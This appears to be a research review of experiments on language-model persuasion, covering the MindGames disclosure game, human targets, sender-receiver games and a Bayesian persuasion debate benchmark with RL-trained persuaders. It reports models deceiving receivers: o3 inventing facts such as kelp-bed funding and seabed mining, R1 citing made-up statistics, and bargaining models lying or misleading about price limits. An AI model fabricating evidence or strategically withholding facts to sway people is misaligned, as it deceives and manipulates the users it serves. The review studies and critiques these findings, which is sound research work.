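The target is a script that repeats back any facts the persuader states, answers questions truthfully, and volunteers nothing. It doesn't respond to flattery or argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks whether each message states any of the nine facts or asks what the target knows or values. The game doesn't let persuaders report false facts.

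In one condition, the persuader's screen shows what the target knows and values. There are then only 16 combinations of missing facts to consider, and a persuader who checks them can win with a single message. In the other condition, this information is hidden and the persuader has to ask for it.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the result and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

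(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracketed term is the chance of then revealing both useful ones. The product peaks at 7.5% when n is 6, and Moore and colleagues rounded this up to a 10% baseline.

### When the persuader has to ask

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people online, who played about 200 games in each condition and earned a dollar for each win. They mainly compared these players with o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. When the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When that information was hidden, people won 29%, and o1-preview did not beat the 10% baseline.

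DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won around 70% with the information shown. GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. With the information hidden, all of them did about as badly as o1-preview.

In the hidden condition, o1-preview revealed facts before it could know which ones would help. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, while people's revealed 0.5. The models also asked too few questions. None asked about everything it needed to know in more than 23% of games, while people did so in about 40%. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models' success rate hardly changed after the first message.

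The researchers ran more hidden-condition games, 20 for each variation, to try to get the models to ask more questions. A hint that questions might be useful didn't help o1-preview win. An example of a well-played game raised its success rate to 60%, and a structured menu of questions and disclosures raised it to 80%, about the same as when it could see the target's mental state. With only 20 games, the true success rate with the menu could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more questions under these prompts but didn't win more often.

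Moore and colleagues conclude that the models lack the causal understanding of other minds that people have. The menu result supports a narrower conclusion, at least for o1-preview. When the prompt listed asking as a possible move, the model could ask the right questions and use the answers, but it seldom did so in open conversation.

Some human participants won every game and others never won. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble reading and understanding the instructions. People did no better when the screen showed them the target's knowledge and values, which fits that suspicion. The gap between 78% and 22% may therefore partly reflect differences in willingness to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information for a one-dollar bonus.

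### People as targets

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in three experiments with OpenAI's o3, the model that came close to the optimum in the grading game. The first experiment used the scripted target and the human results from 2025. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers assigned them. In the third, the targets answered a survey about their real views and then chose for themselves.

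| Target | Persuader | Wins, target's mind shown | Wins, target's mind hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | People | 22% | 29% |
| Script | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| Person with own values | People | 54% | 37% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |

Against the scripted target, o3 repeated o1-preview's pattern, although it did ask questions. In the hidden condition, it averaged 4.7 inquiries and 5.3 disclosures per game, while people averaged 6.1 and 2.5. Two well-chosen disclosures are enough to win. In one printed game, o3 opened by telling the target that A would speed up development and raise public trust. Three messages later, it asked about the target's preferences and learned that the target disliked both effects.

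With human targets, o3 had the higher success rate in all four comparisons. Its lead was statistically significant only when it was shown the target's mental state, with p = 0.005 for assigned values and p = 0.013 for real ones. After the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, the p-value for real values rose to 0.051, just above the 5% threshold. When the target's mental state was hidden, the differences of 17 and 6 percentage points could be due to chance.

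The samples are small because Moore and colleagues kept only games in which the target's choice before the conversation matched the target's values. That left 184 of 413 games with assigned values and 146 of 422 with real ones. The 94% figure is based on 18 games, and o3 won 17 of them. When the researchers included the mismatched games, o3's lead with real values became significant in both conditions. But some of those targets may have favored the persuader's proposal from the start, so a win isn't clear evidence of persuasion.

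Both models are now old, and neither paper tests a model released after April 2025, so the hidden-condition failures are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

### What persuaded people

To test whether the choice of facts explained the wins, Moore and colleagues took the facts from each conversation with a human target and calculated what the script would have chosen. With assigned values and the target's mind hidden, the script would have accepted the persuader's proposal in 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. Human targets accepted o3's proposal in 51% of games and human persuaders' proposals in 34%. With real values, across both conditions, o3 won 66% of its games but would have won 12% against the script, while human persuaders won 45% but would have won 4%.

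Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning which facts to reveal, as it must with the script. They suggest that it uses rhetoric and familiar arguments, and sometimes changes how much a person values something. People also volunteer what they know and want, so a persuader has less need to ask. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 made only 0.4 inquiries per game.

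Part of the gap arises because the script always settles ties against the persuader, while people can settle them either way. In 20% of the games with assigned values, the person and the script would have chosen different proposals that looked equally good on the facts disclosed. The GPT-4o classifier also misses facts. In a check of 74 messages, a human rater found disclosures in 34, and GPT-4o missed eight of those. The script can't take a useful fact into account if the classifier misses it, so the calculated success rates may be somewhat too low.

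Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 won people over by flooding them with information, but their statistical controls don't support this well. The number of different facts disclosed was not clearly related to success in either experiment. With assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success once the analysis accounted for who the persuader was. Since o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, the effect of length is hard to separate from everything else about o3.

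o3's advantage may also have come from making things up. The game gives only the direction of each effect, such as whether a proposal raises or lowers the health of marine ecosystems. In the printed conversations, o3 told one human target that an ocean energy proposal would spend 2% of its revenue on restoring kelp beds and coral, and told another that dietitians had helped draft a lunch menu. o3 fabricated both claims, since nothing in the information it had supports them. The researchers don't report how often o3 or the human persuaders did this. The experiments with human targets therefore aren't strict disclosure games, and o3's advantage in them could come from selection, argument or invention.

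Asking the sender for more information protects the receiver only if the sender has to answer truthfully. In one of these conversations, a target who was leaning toward the ocean energy proposal asked what the rival proposal A involved. In reply, o3 described dredged channels, seabed mining and collapsing fish nurseries, none of which came from the game.

The effect of persuasion on the targets is less clear. With assigned values, people's choices were never worse for them than the script's would have been, and were better in 19% of games. But they seem to have rarely chosen the proposal that was best for them. Targets could earn a dollar for each game in which they did, and they averaged nine cents each in total over about three games.

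### A target that reads nothing into silence

Moore and colleagues call the scripted target "naively rational" because it takes every disclosure at face value and infers nothing from what the persuader leaves out. Unraveling depends on a receiver who assumes the worst about whatever the sender conceals, as Ali and colleagues put it.

Suppose the target in the worked example reasoned that way. It knows that it is missing two facts about B, and it can tell that the persuader wants A. If B had sped up development or lowered public trust, the persuader would have had good reason to say so. The persuader's silence therefore suggests that both effects are favorable. The target would then score B at 2 and choose it, so the omission that wins against the script would make the persuader lose.

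The researchers' program generates only games in which a target that knew all nine facts would not choose the persuader's proposal. A target that knew this should therefore refuse whatever the persuader recommends.

A high score in MindGames thus measures skill at withholding information from someone who doesn't expect it, which would be useful against a trusting customer. The scores don't measure how well a persuader would do against a skeptical receiver, or whether o3 would disclose more if the target reacted to silence. A persuader that chose to answer every question and mention every drawback would lose every game, and the score would not distinguish it from one that revealed too much by mistake.

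### How people handle silence

Real people fall somewhere between the script and the fully skeptical receiver. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a simple laboratory sender-receiver game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the unfavorable. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

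A small example shows how the two mistakes are connected. Let a product's quality be a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and let the seller either prove the quality or say nothing. The seller wants the buyer to guess as high as possible. If buyers guess 2.5 when the seller is silent, sellers with a quality of 1 or 2 stay silent and the rest disclose. The average quality of the silent sellers' products is then 1.5, so buyers guess a full point too high. If buyers learned this and lowered their guess to 1.5, sellers with a quality of 2 would start to disclose, and only sellers with a quality of 1 would stay silent.

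How much a seller should withhold thus depends on how receivers interpret silence. Jin and colleagues asked their participants about this directly. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a reasonable response to receivers who did not hold it against them.

The human senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment withheld information because they had judged their receivers correctly. When o3 faced the scripted receiver without being told its mental state, it revealed facts before it had learned enough about the receiver to know which ones would help. When the researchers gave it that information, o3 selected facts far better than people did. The two experiments don't allow a direct comparison of how often people and models withhold information, because a sender in Jin and colleagues'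 game only has to decide whether its news is good or bad, while a persuader in MindGames has to find the right combination of facts.

Human senders don't always withhold either. In Fréchette and colleagues' game, senders who couldn't lie ended up revealing almost everything. How much senders withhold seems to depend heavily on the details of the game, which is one more reason to test models and people under the same rules.

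### Model senders under scrutiny

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) is the closest existing test of unraveling with model senders. In its game, MixTalk, the sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver must estimate all of them. Half of the facts are checkable, but the game charges the receiver for each check and allows only a few. It also charges the sender a small amount for each claim and penalizes the sender if a reliable check contradicts the claim.

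Mahmud and colleagues changed these rules for one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free to make and the receiver couldn't check anything, Grok made many more false claims. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of any fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavorable facts, as the human senders did in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

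A sender can benefit from staying silent when claims carry a penalty or when receivers are naive, so Grok's omissions don't show that a mistake by the model caused unraveling to fail.

Mahmud and colleagues measured whether receivers penalized senders for leaving facts out. For each omitted fact, they calculated how far the receiver's estimate fell below the fact's average value, then added up the results, weighted by importance. Across the five models they tested as receivers, the total ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 in the version with 12 facts. Senders left out only about 28% of the facts by weight in that version, so receivers had little to mark down. The version with 24 facts gives clearer evidence, because senders left out about 59% by weight. The totals for Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini were still between −0.02 and 0. On average, these receivers assumed a missing fact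 had about its average value, much as the MindGames script does.

There are some signs that senders in the smaller version did worse by staying silent. The table's second and third columns weight each fact by its importance to the sender, and false claims count for more the further they are from the truth.

| Sender, 12 facts | Facts left out | False claims about checkable facts | Average payoff |
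|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

The two models that left out the most facts had the lowest scores. GPT-5 mini did about as well as Grok with far fewer false claims, so a model didn't need to fabricate to score well. But five models are too few to separate the effect of leaving out facts from the effects of other differences between the models. Gemini, for example, also gave much less convincing justifications than the others.

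When nothing prevents lying, models don't limit themselves to choosing which true facts to reveal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models bargain over groceries and other cheap goods. In some games, one side knew both players' price limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model rated the informed side's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is a misleading but technically true statement, and 2 is withholding without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in the informed role. These averages could come from misleading truths or from a mixture of lies and silence, but either way the models were less honest on average than a sender who only withholds.

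Private information didn't help the informed side, which got only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade, although theory gives it the advantage. The uninformed side usually opened with an offer beyond the informed side's true limit, while the informed side made a less demanding first offer and conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' result fits the pattern in MindGames, where having private information did not ensure that a model used it well.

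*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) comes closest to testing a legal duty. It studies markets where a model acts as an expert who knows what treatment a customer needs. Experts with no stated objective, or a self-interested one, planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price, and model customers mostly stayed away. A liability rule that ruled out inadequate treatment brought all the customers back. The rule worked by restricting what the expert could do, without requiring it to tell the customer anything.

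No published experiment appears to have required a model sender to disclose facts, or to have paired one with a receiver that assumes the worst about every missing fact. MindGames could test both with small changes. To test required disclosure, researchers could require the persuader in its prompt to state every fact that might change the target's choice, then count the facts it leaves out. To test a skeptical receiver, they could have the target's script score missing facts about the persuader's proposal as bad and missing facts about rival proposals as good. In some games, the persuader's proposal would also need to be the best one for the target, since otherwise full disclosure could never win. A persuader in those games should reveal everything, and one that withheld facts would gain nothing by doing so.

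## Persuasion gains in free-text debate

With human targets in MindGames, o3 won largely through arguments and details that were not among the game's nine facts. Cheng and You's game (ICLR 2026) has no list of facts. The sender argues for a disputed claim in its own words, and its score is the rise in a second model's support for the claim. They read the results as evidence that strong models persuade as Bayesian persuasion theory predicts.

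The claims come from four collections of human arguments: a set of controversial topics from Anthropic, the website debate.org, the Perspectrum dataset, which draws on other debate sites, and the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Examples include the claims that seat-belt laws exist to raise money from fines and that children under 16 should be allowed smartphones. The test set has 475 claims according to the main text and 375 according to an appendix.

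The receiver is Llama-3.1-8B, the same small model used for every role in Li and colleagues' letters. It first rates its support for the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), explains its opinion, and asks a question. The sender replies, and the receiver gives a new rating. The game lasts either one exchange or three. The persuasion gain is the change in the rating, averaged over the claims.

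In the formal game, the sender receives the state, the prior and the payoffs. The printed prompts contain much less. The sender's prompt describes the sender as knowing the true state or having informative signals about it, but supplies only the claim, which Cheng and You treat as the state. The receiver's prompt describes the receiver as a Bayesian decision-maker who knows that the sender wants to influence it and who does best by holding a correct opinion. In effect, the game is cheap talk by a sender with no private information beyond what it learned in training.

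### The gains

| Sender | Gain after one exchange | Gain after three |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how persuasive current models are. R1's gain of 1.27 points is about a fifth of the scale's six-point range. Cheng and You report 18% because they divide by seven.

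They also conclude that persuasion improves with model size. The Llama models don't support this, since the 70-billion-parameter version gained only 0.02 more than the 8-billion one over three exchanges. The three smallest senders, all about the same size, differed by ten times as much. The top three models stand out, but they differ from the rest in much more than size. The results also have no error margins, so the small differences after one exchange may be noise.

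R1 gained more than five times as much in three exchanges as in one. Cheng and You attribute the jump to adaptation, because a sender with several turns can respond to the receiver's questions. But the longer game also uses a different sender prompt, which tells the model to plan for its long-run payoff. The receiver also rates the same claim repeatedly, and its ratings may drift upward whatever it reads. Cheng and You report no control in which the receiver gets no argument or an irrelevant one. Llama 3.2 3B without extra training, the weakest sender in the study, gives a rough idea of the drift, since it gained −0.01 in one exchange and 0.21 in three. Drift therefore probably explains only a small part of R1's gain of 1.27.

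That reassurance applies only to the Llama receiver. Cheng and You also tried two others:

| Receiver | R1, one exchange | R1, three | Llama 3.2 3B, one exchange | Llama 3.2 3B, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.21 | 1.34 |

After one exchange, the weakest sender had moved Mistral five times as far as R1 had moved Llama. Replacing that sender with R1 added only 0.27 to Mistral's movement, so most of the movement depended little on which model was the sender. Llama moved least after one exchange, which fits Cheng and You's description of it as the least persuadable receiver, but after three exchanges Qwen had moved less than Llama.

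### How large a gain Bayes' rule allows

Suppose the receiver's rating rises in a straight line with μ, its probability that the claim is true, from 1 when μ is 0 to 7 when μ is 1. The rating is then 1 + 6μ. Bayes plausibility requires the posteriors to average to the prior μ₀, so

average final rating = 1 + 6 × Σ τ(μ) · μ = 1 + 6μ₀ = initial rating.

The average gain is zero whatever the sender does. If good arguments raise the rating from 4 to 5.8 half of the time, it must drop to 2.2 the other half, when the arguments are weaker than the receiver expected. Kamenica and Gentzkow note more generally that the prosecutor can benefit only because the judge's action is not linear in her beliefs.

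The sender has a little room to raise the average rating because the receiver can answer only in whole numbers. Suppose the receiver rounds 1 + 6μ to the nearest whole number, with ties rounded up. At a prior of 0.4, the unrounded rating is 3.4, so the receiver answers 3. The best scheme gives the receiver a belief of 5/12 in 90% of cases, where 3.5 rounds up to 4, and a belief of 1/4 in the other 10%, where 2.5 rounds up to 3. This raises the average rating to 3.9, a gain of 0.9.

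Rounding lowers the first rating by at most half a point and raises the last by at most half a point, so the average gain from rounding can't exceed 1 point. If receivers' priors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible average is just under half a point. These limits also hold for a sender without commitment, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's upper bound covers every communication game with the same payoffs. R1 exceeded both limits, gaining 1.27 points from Llama and 1.81 from Mistral. Chance variation in which claims were true is unlikely to explain this, since with 475 independent claims it would add a standard error of at most 0.14 points.

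A large average gain therefore means that at least one assumption behind the limit must be wrong: the rating may not be linear in belief, the claims may be true more often than the receiver's prior implies, or the receiver may not be Bayesian. Such a gain can't simply be treated as a good approximation to optimal Bayesian persuasion.

**The rating.** Cheng and You don't specify how much the receiver loses by each wrong answer. If its loss is the distance between its rating and the truth, with 7 for a true claim and 1 for a false one, its best answer is 7 when the claim is more likely true than false, and otherwise 1. It then effectively has two choices, like the courtroom judge. At a prior of 0.3, the optimal scheme would raise its average rating from 1 to 4.6, so a large gain would not be surprising. But such a receiver would almost never call itself neutral, and Llama does so at the start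 of every conversation Cheng and You print. Llama's rating could still follow a milder curve as the claim becomes more likely to be true. Researchers could look for such a curve by asking the receiver for a probability as well as a rating. They could also use a 100-point scale to reduce the effect of rounding. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain from persuasion can become arbitrarily small when the receiver has many actions to choose from.

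One of the printed claims is that ice melts into water when sufficiently heated. Llama's response was neutral on this claim but added that it was probably a basic scientific fact. If the receiver starts at 4 on every claim and 70% of the claims are true, a sender that revealed the truth would raise the average rating to 1 + 6 × 0.7, or 5.2. This gain of 1.2 would be close to R1's, and the receiver would have updated correctly and ended up better informed.

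The theory covers such cases if the players can start with different priors. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. With a shared prior, no policy experiment helps her, because her payoff is concave in his beliefs. But if she is more confident in the policy than he is, she expects evidence to raise his confidence on average, and it does if she is right.

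For most of Cheng and You's claims, nobody can check whether the receiver moved toward the truth. One claim, for example, is that the stigma against physical violence is unreasonable compared with attitudes to other kinds of harm, and no dataset contains the answer to that. Testing each claim together with its negation would be a partial solution. For a factual claim, exactly one of the two is true, so half of the statements would be true even if the researchers didn't know which half. If receivers started from an average belief of one half and still became more supportive on average, an excess of true claims could not be the reason.

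The sender is instructed to argue for the claim whether or not it is true, so the receiver learns nothing about its truth from the fact that the sender argues for it. The quality of the argument is informative only to the extent that true claims are easier to argue for, and a more skillful sender makes that difference smaller.

Llama doesn't seem to have discounted R1's arguments on these grounds. In the conversation about violence, R1 cited federal sentencing data, a University of Washington study, and a German school program that supposedly cut stigma by 40%. Its prompt supplied none of this. Llama's written reasoning called the sentencing figures "particularly striking" and gave them as a reason for its rating of 6. A receiver that accounted for how easily a sender can invent statistics should have changed its rating less.

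### Testing the receiver

To support their use of Llama as the receiver, Cheng and You recruited 45 people online, who read its conversations with R1 and submitted 149 assessments. The participants judged the direction of Llama's update reasonable in 77% of cases after the first exchange, 83% after the second and 85% after the third. They rated the size of the updates at about 5 on a seven-point scale from very unreasonable to very reasonable. These results are clearly above the benchmarks Cheng and You use, which are 50% for direction and the midpoint of 4 for size. They report no significant evidence of updates that contradict Bayesian principles.

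The check was unlikely to produce such evidence. Participants were told that more support, less support or no change could all be reasonable, depending on the message. More importantly, a reader can't detect a bias in the average from one conversation, because moving up a point after a good argument looks sensible each time, and the reader can't see that the matching downward moves are missing from the other conversations. The check does show that people usually find Llama's responses plausible, which matters if the aim is to imitate an ordinary listener.

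He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test models' updating statistically. A Bayesian can't predict which way her own belief will move, since she would already have moved it. The researchers had a judge model estimate how strongly a model favored an answer before and after it reasoned about a question, and fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief.

β₁ is zero for a Bayesian. When models reasoned step by step, it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so they tended to move further toward whatever they already favored. The average was 0.04 on forecasting questions and 0.10 on posts from ChangeMyView, one of Cheng and You's sources. With a β₁ of 0.10, a model that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.05 more in each step than one that starts at 0.3.

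This makes a perfectly Bayesian receiver less plausible, as does earlier research, cited in the paper, showing that models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. But the paper doesn't test Llama-3.1-8B, and it measures how models respond to their own reasoning, not to someone else's message. The slope, β₁, is also the wrong measure for detecting successful persuasion, because if a sender raised every receiver's belief by the same amount, β₁ would be zero and the whole effect would be in β₀. Cheng and You's data could be used to test whether both coefficients are zero, as they would be for a Bayesian receiver with an accurate prior.

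A second test could use the three-exchange games. For a Bayesian, beliefs move only as much as uncertainty falls. If μ₀ is the first belief and μ₃ the last, the squared changes from one exchange to the next should add up, on average, to

μ₀(1 − μ₀) − μ₃(1 − μ₃).

A receiver whose beliefs move more than this is overreacting to what it reads or reversing earlier updates. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both kinds of test to model agents and corrects for noise in the measured beliefs. That correction would be useful here, because a receiver that by chance rates a claim too low the first time will tend to rate it higher the second time, even without being persuaded.

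### Two predictions from the theory

Cheng and You give two other reasons to think the models' behavior matches the theory. The first concerns the receiver's prior, which they measure as the probability Llama assigns to "yes" when shown the claim. They expected the largest gains at intermediate priors, because a receiver with a low prior is hard to persuade and one with a high prior already mostly agrees. They found larger gains at medium to high priors, which is roughly the predicted pattern.

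The exact prediction depends on the beliefs at which the receiver changes its action. In the courtroom, the prosecutor's best gain is twice the prior as long as the prior is below 0.5. It is 0.2 at a prior of 0.1 and 0.8 at a prior of 0.4, then drops to zero at 0.5, where the judge convicts anyway. A rounded seven-point rating has six points at which the action changes, so the best gain would rise and drop six times between priors of 0 and 1 instead of forming one hump. One would also expect the broad pattern that Cheng and You describe from gullible receivers, since they also have no room above 7 and may also resist a claim they firmly reject.

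The second reason concerns adaptive disclosure, which means adjusting how much to reveal as a conversation goes on. Cheng and You take the theory from a 2017 paper by the economist Jeffrey Ely, in which the state changes over time. Suppose a change has a 10% chance of happening each day until it does, and the receiver takes the sender's preferred action until she thinks the change has more likely than not happened. The sender knows whether it has. He does best to say nothing for six days, while her belief that it has happened rises to 0.47. On the seventh day her belief would reach 0.52 and she would stop, so he starts to disclose the change some of the time. He commits to a policy under which the overall chance of an announcement that day is about 4%. If she then hears nothing, her belief is only 0.5 and she continues.

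Little of this applies to the debates. The truth about seat-belt laws doesn't change between the first exchange and the third, although the sender's prompt mentions a state that evolves over time. The best sender in Ely's example stays silent at first, whereas a debater has to argue from its first turn.

Cheng and You's proposed measure of disclosure is conditional mutual information,

I(Mₜ; Ωₜ | Hₜ₋₁),

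which is how much the message Mₜ reveals about the state Ωₜ to someone who already knows the history Hₜ₋₁. They can't calculate this from the debates, so they measure how similar in meaning the sender's messages are. Larger models' messages became less similar to one another as the conversations continued, and Cheng and You interpret this as more sophisticated disclosure.

Similarity between messages is a poor substitute for the mutual information between message and state. A sender that makes up a new statistic every turn produces very different messages that reveal nothing about the state, while one that repeats a decisive fact in the same words appears to be withholding information. If the state is the claim itself and the sender's prompt never varies it, the mutual information is zero because there is no uncertainty about the state. The result does show that larger models repeat themselves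 less, which may well make them more persuasive.

Cheng and You also had a model label each message with its three main persuasion strategies, from a list of eight. Evidence, credibility and impact were the most common for both small and large models, so Cheng and You conclude that the senders rely mainly on information. But the labels only describe the type of appeal, so an invented study would still count as evidence.

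Comparing a model's gain with the best possible gain, V(μ₀) − v̂(μ₀), would settle how well the model persuades. Cheng and You define the best possible gain but never calculate it. In their theory appendix, they restate Ely's results without applying them to any of the claims, and they acknowledge that optimal strategies in natural language are hard to compute.

### Training a small persuader

The persuasion gain can also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make its higher-scoring outputs more likely. Cheng and You trained Llama 3.2 3B this way on about 2,700 claims, with a fixed Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO compares each message's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, while GRPO compares it with the rewards of other messages written for the same prompt.

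The printed reward formula subtracts the highest payoff the sender could get from any action by the receiver. That payoff is always 7 on this scale, so no message could earn a positive reward. The positive gains in the results imply that the evaluation instead subtracted the receiver's initial rating, as the definition of a persuasion gain requires. The error shouldn't affect which messages the training favors, because neither number varies between messages about the same claim.

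| Receiver | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

These gains are over three exchanges. After one exchange with the Llama receiver, the gain rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. Training put the 3B model ahead of the untrained Mistral and Qwen senders and just behind Llama 3.1 8B, but its gain was still far below R1's 1.27.

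The improvement carried over to two receivers not used in training, which Cheng and You take as a sign that the sender wasn't purely exploiting one model's quirks. This is a reasonable inference, but the receivers may share a weakness, such as a preference for long and confident answers. The printed examples suggest that length may matter. When the untrained model wrote three sentences about melting ice, Llama stayed neutral. After PPO, the model wrote several paragraphs and hit the length limit. Llama then leaned toward the claim and credited the explanation, even though it wrongly stated that continued heating gradually raises the melting point. Cheng and You say the trained models include more information and are better calibrated, but they don't check the messages for accuracy, and a reward based only on the receiver's rating doesn't penalize fabrication.

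### The case for a common measure

Cheng and You defend their framework mainly on practical grounds. Earlier studies of persuasion by language models used different tasks and measures, and many depended on human judges, who are expensive and disagree with one another. Asking a model to rate how persuasive a text sounds is cheaper, but they cite work by Anthropic in which such ratings correlated poorly with people's judgments. A persuasion gain measures a change in what the receiver does. It needs only a claim and a receiver, so researchers can turn any collection of debates into a test, rerun it on each new model, and use the same number as a training reward.

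Rating gains work well for comparing senders against one fixed receiver. R1 raised Llama's ratings more than GPT-4o did on all four datasets, in both the short and the long game, and that finding doesn't depend on whether Llama is Bayesian. Gains are harder to compare across tasks, because a point gained on whether ice melts doesn't mean the same as a point gained on smartphones for children, and the largest possible gain differs from claim to claim. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain would make them comparable, but that requires a known prior, known payoffs and a state that varies.

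Resolved forecasting questions would supply part of this. Each has a true answer, and researchers could give the sender real evidence that the receiver lacks. They could then measure both how far the sender moved the receiver's forecasts and whether those forecasts became more accurate, which would distinguish a sender that informs the receiver from one that only persuades.

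## How the choice of receiver changes the result

Cheng and You's weakest sender barely changed Llama's ratings in one exchange but raised Mistral's by more than a point. Other experiments use receivers that aren't language models, and a strategy that works best on one kind of receiver can fail completely on another.

| Receiver | How it treats a message | Sender's best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian calculator | Updates exactly on the announced scheme | The optimal scheme, with a margin if the receiver's prior is uncertain |
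| Fitted decoder | Estimates what each message has meant in the past | The optimal scheme, with no need to announce it |
| Script | Applies a fixed rule | Whatever triggers the desired action under that rule |
| Language model | Responds to content, order and wording | Depends on the model, so the sender has to experiment |
| Person | Varies from one person to the next | A scheme more truthful than the optimal one |

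A fitted decoder responds to the scheme the sender actually uses, so the sender gets the same benefit as if it had committed to that scheme in advance. A prosecutor facing a judge who responds this way would do best to call 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty. In the cheap-talk game that Hasani Balyani and colleagues studied, the sender would do best with any message from which the decoder can recover the exact state. This requires the decoder to read the message format correctly, which it did not do in their first analysis.

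A sender should be more careful when the receiver has limited data. Suppose the judge estimates how reliable the word "guilty" is from 100 past cases in which the prosecutor used it. If he says "guilty" of innocent defendants at a rate of 3/7, her estimate will fall below one half by chance about half of the time, and she will then acquit everyone. The prosecutor does best at a rate of about 0.30, which gets him an average of 49 convictions per 100 defendants, instead of the 60 he would get at 3/7 if the judge knew the word's true reliability.

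If the receiver is a script, the sender only has to find the right input, such as the two useful facts in MindGames. The sender can't solve for a language model or a person this way without knowing how they update their beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, by Cheng, Shen, Griffiths and Henderson (June 2026), tries to supply that knowledge. It instructs or trains language models to follow equations that psychologists and economists use to describe human errors.

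### Four ways to update

Let μ₀ be the prior probability of guilt. A piece of evidence turns up with probability p₁ if the defendant is guilty and p₀ if he is innocent. A Bayesian's posterior is

ν = μ₀p₁ / (μ₀p₁ + (1 − μ₀)p₀).

Affine distortion pulls this toward a reference belief ν*, with a weight χ between 0 and 1:

χν* + (1 − χ)ν.

If the reference belief is the prior, the receiver is conservative and moves only part of the way.

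Motivated updating also mixes the posterior with a reference belief, but the weight depends on the evidence. Weak evidence hardly moves the receiver, while strong evidence moves her a lot. The paper's equation puts the weight χ on the prior, but its prompt puts χ on the Bayesian posterior, which is the version that produces this effect:

χν + (1 − χ)μ₀.

In the prompting experiments, χ is the average strength rating (from 0 to 1) of the evidence so far, raised to the tenth power.

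The economist David Grether's model raises the prior and the likelihoods to powers α and β:

μ₀^α p₁^β / (μ₀^α p₁^β + (1 − μ₀)^α p₀^β).

This is Bayes' rule when both powers are 1. An α below 1 means the receiver neglects the base rate. A β below 1 means she reacts too little to evidence, and a β above 1 means she reacts too much.

With the courtroom prior of 0.3 and a witness statement with p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.2, a Bayesian judge's belief rises to 0.63, so she convicts. A conservative judge with χ = 0.5 reaches only 0.47 and acquits. A motivated judge who rates the statement's strength at 0.9 gives it a weight of 0.35 and ends at 0.42. If she rated it at 0.6, the weight would be 0.006 and her belief would hardly change. A Grether judge with α = 1 and β = 2 reaches 0.87.

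The prosecutor's best scheme changes with the judge's rule:

| Judge | Innocent defendants he can call guilty | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 43% | 60 |
| Conservative, χ = 0.5 | 18% | 43 |
| Over-reacting, α = 1 and β = 2 | 65% | 76 |

The prosecutor gets more convictions from the over-reacting judge than the 60 that a rational judge allows. The conservative judge convicts only when the Bayesian posterior reaches 0.7, so the textbook scheme would get him no convictions from her.

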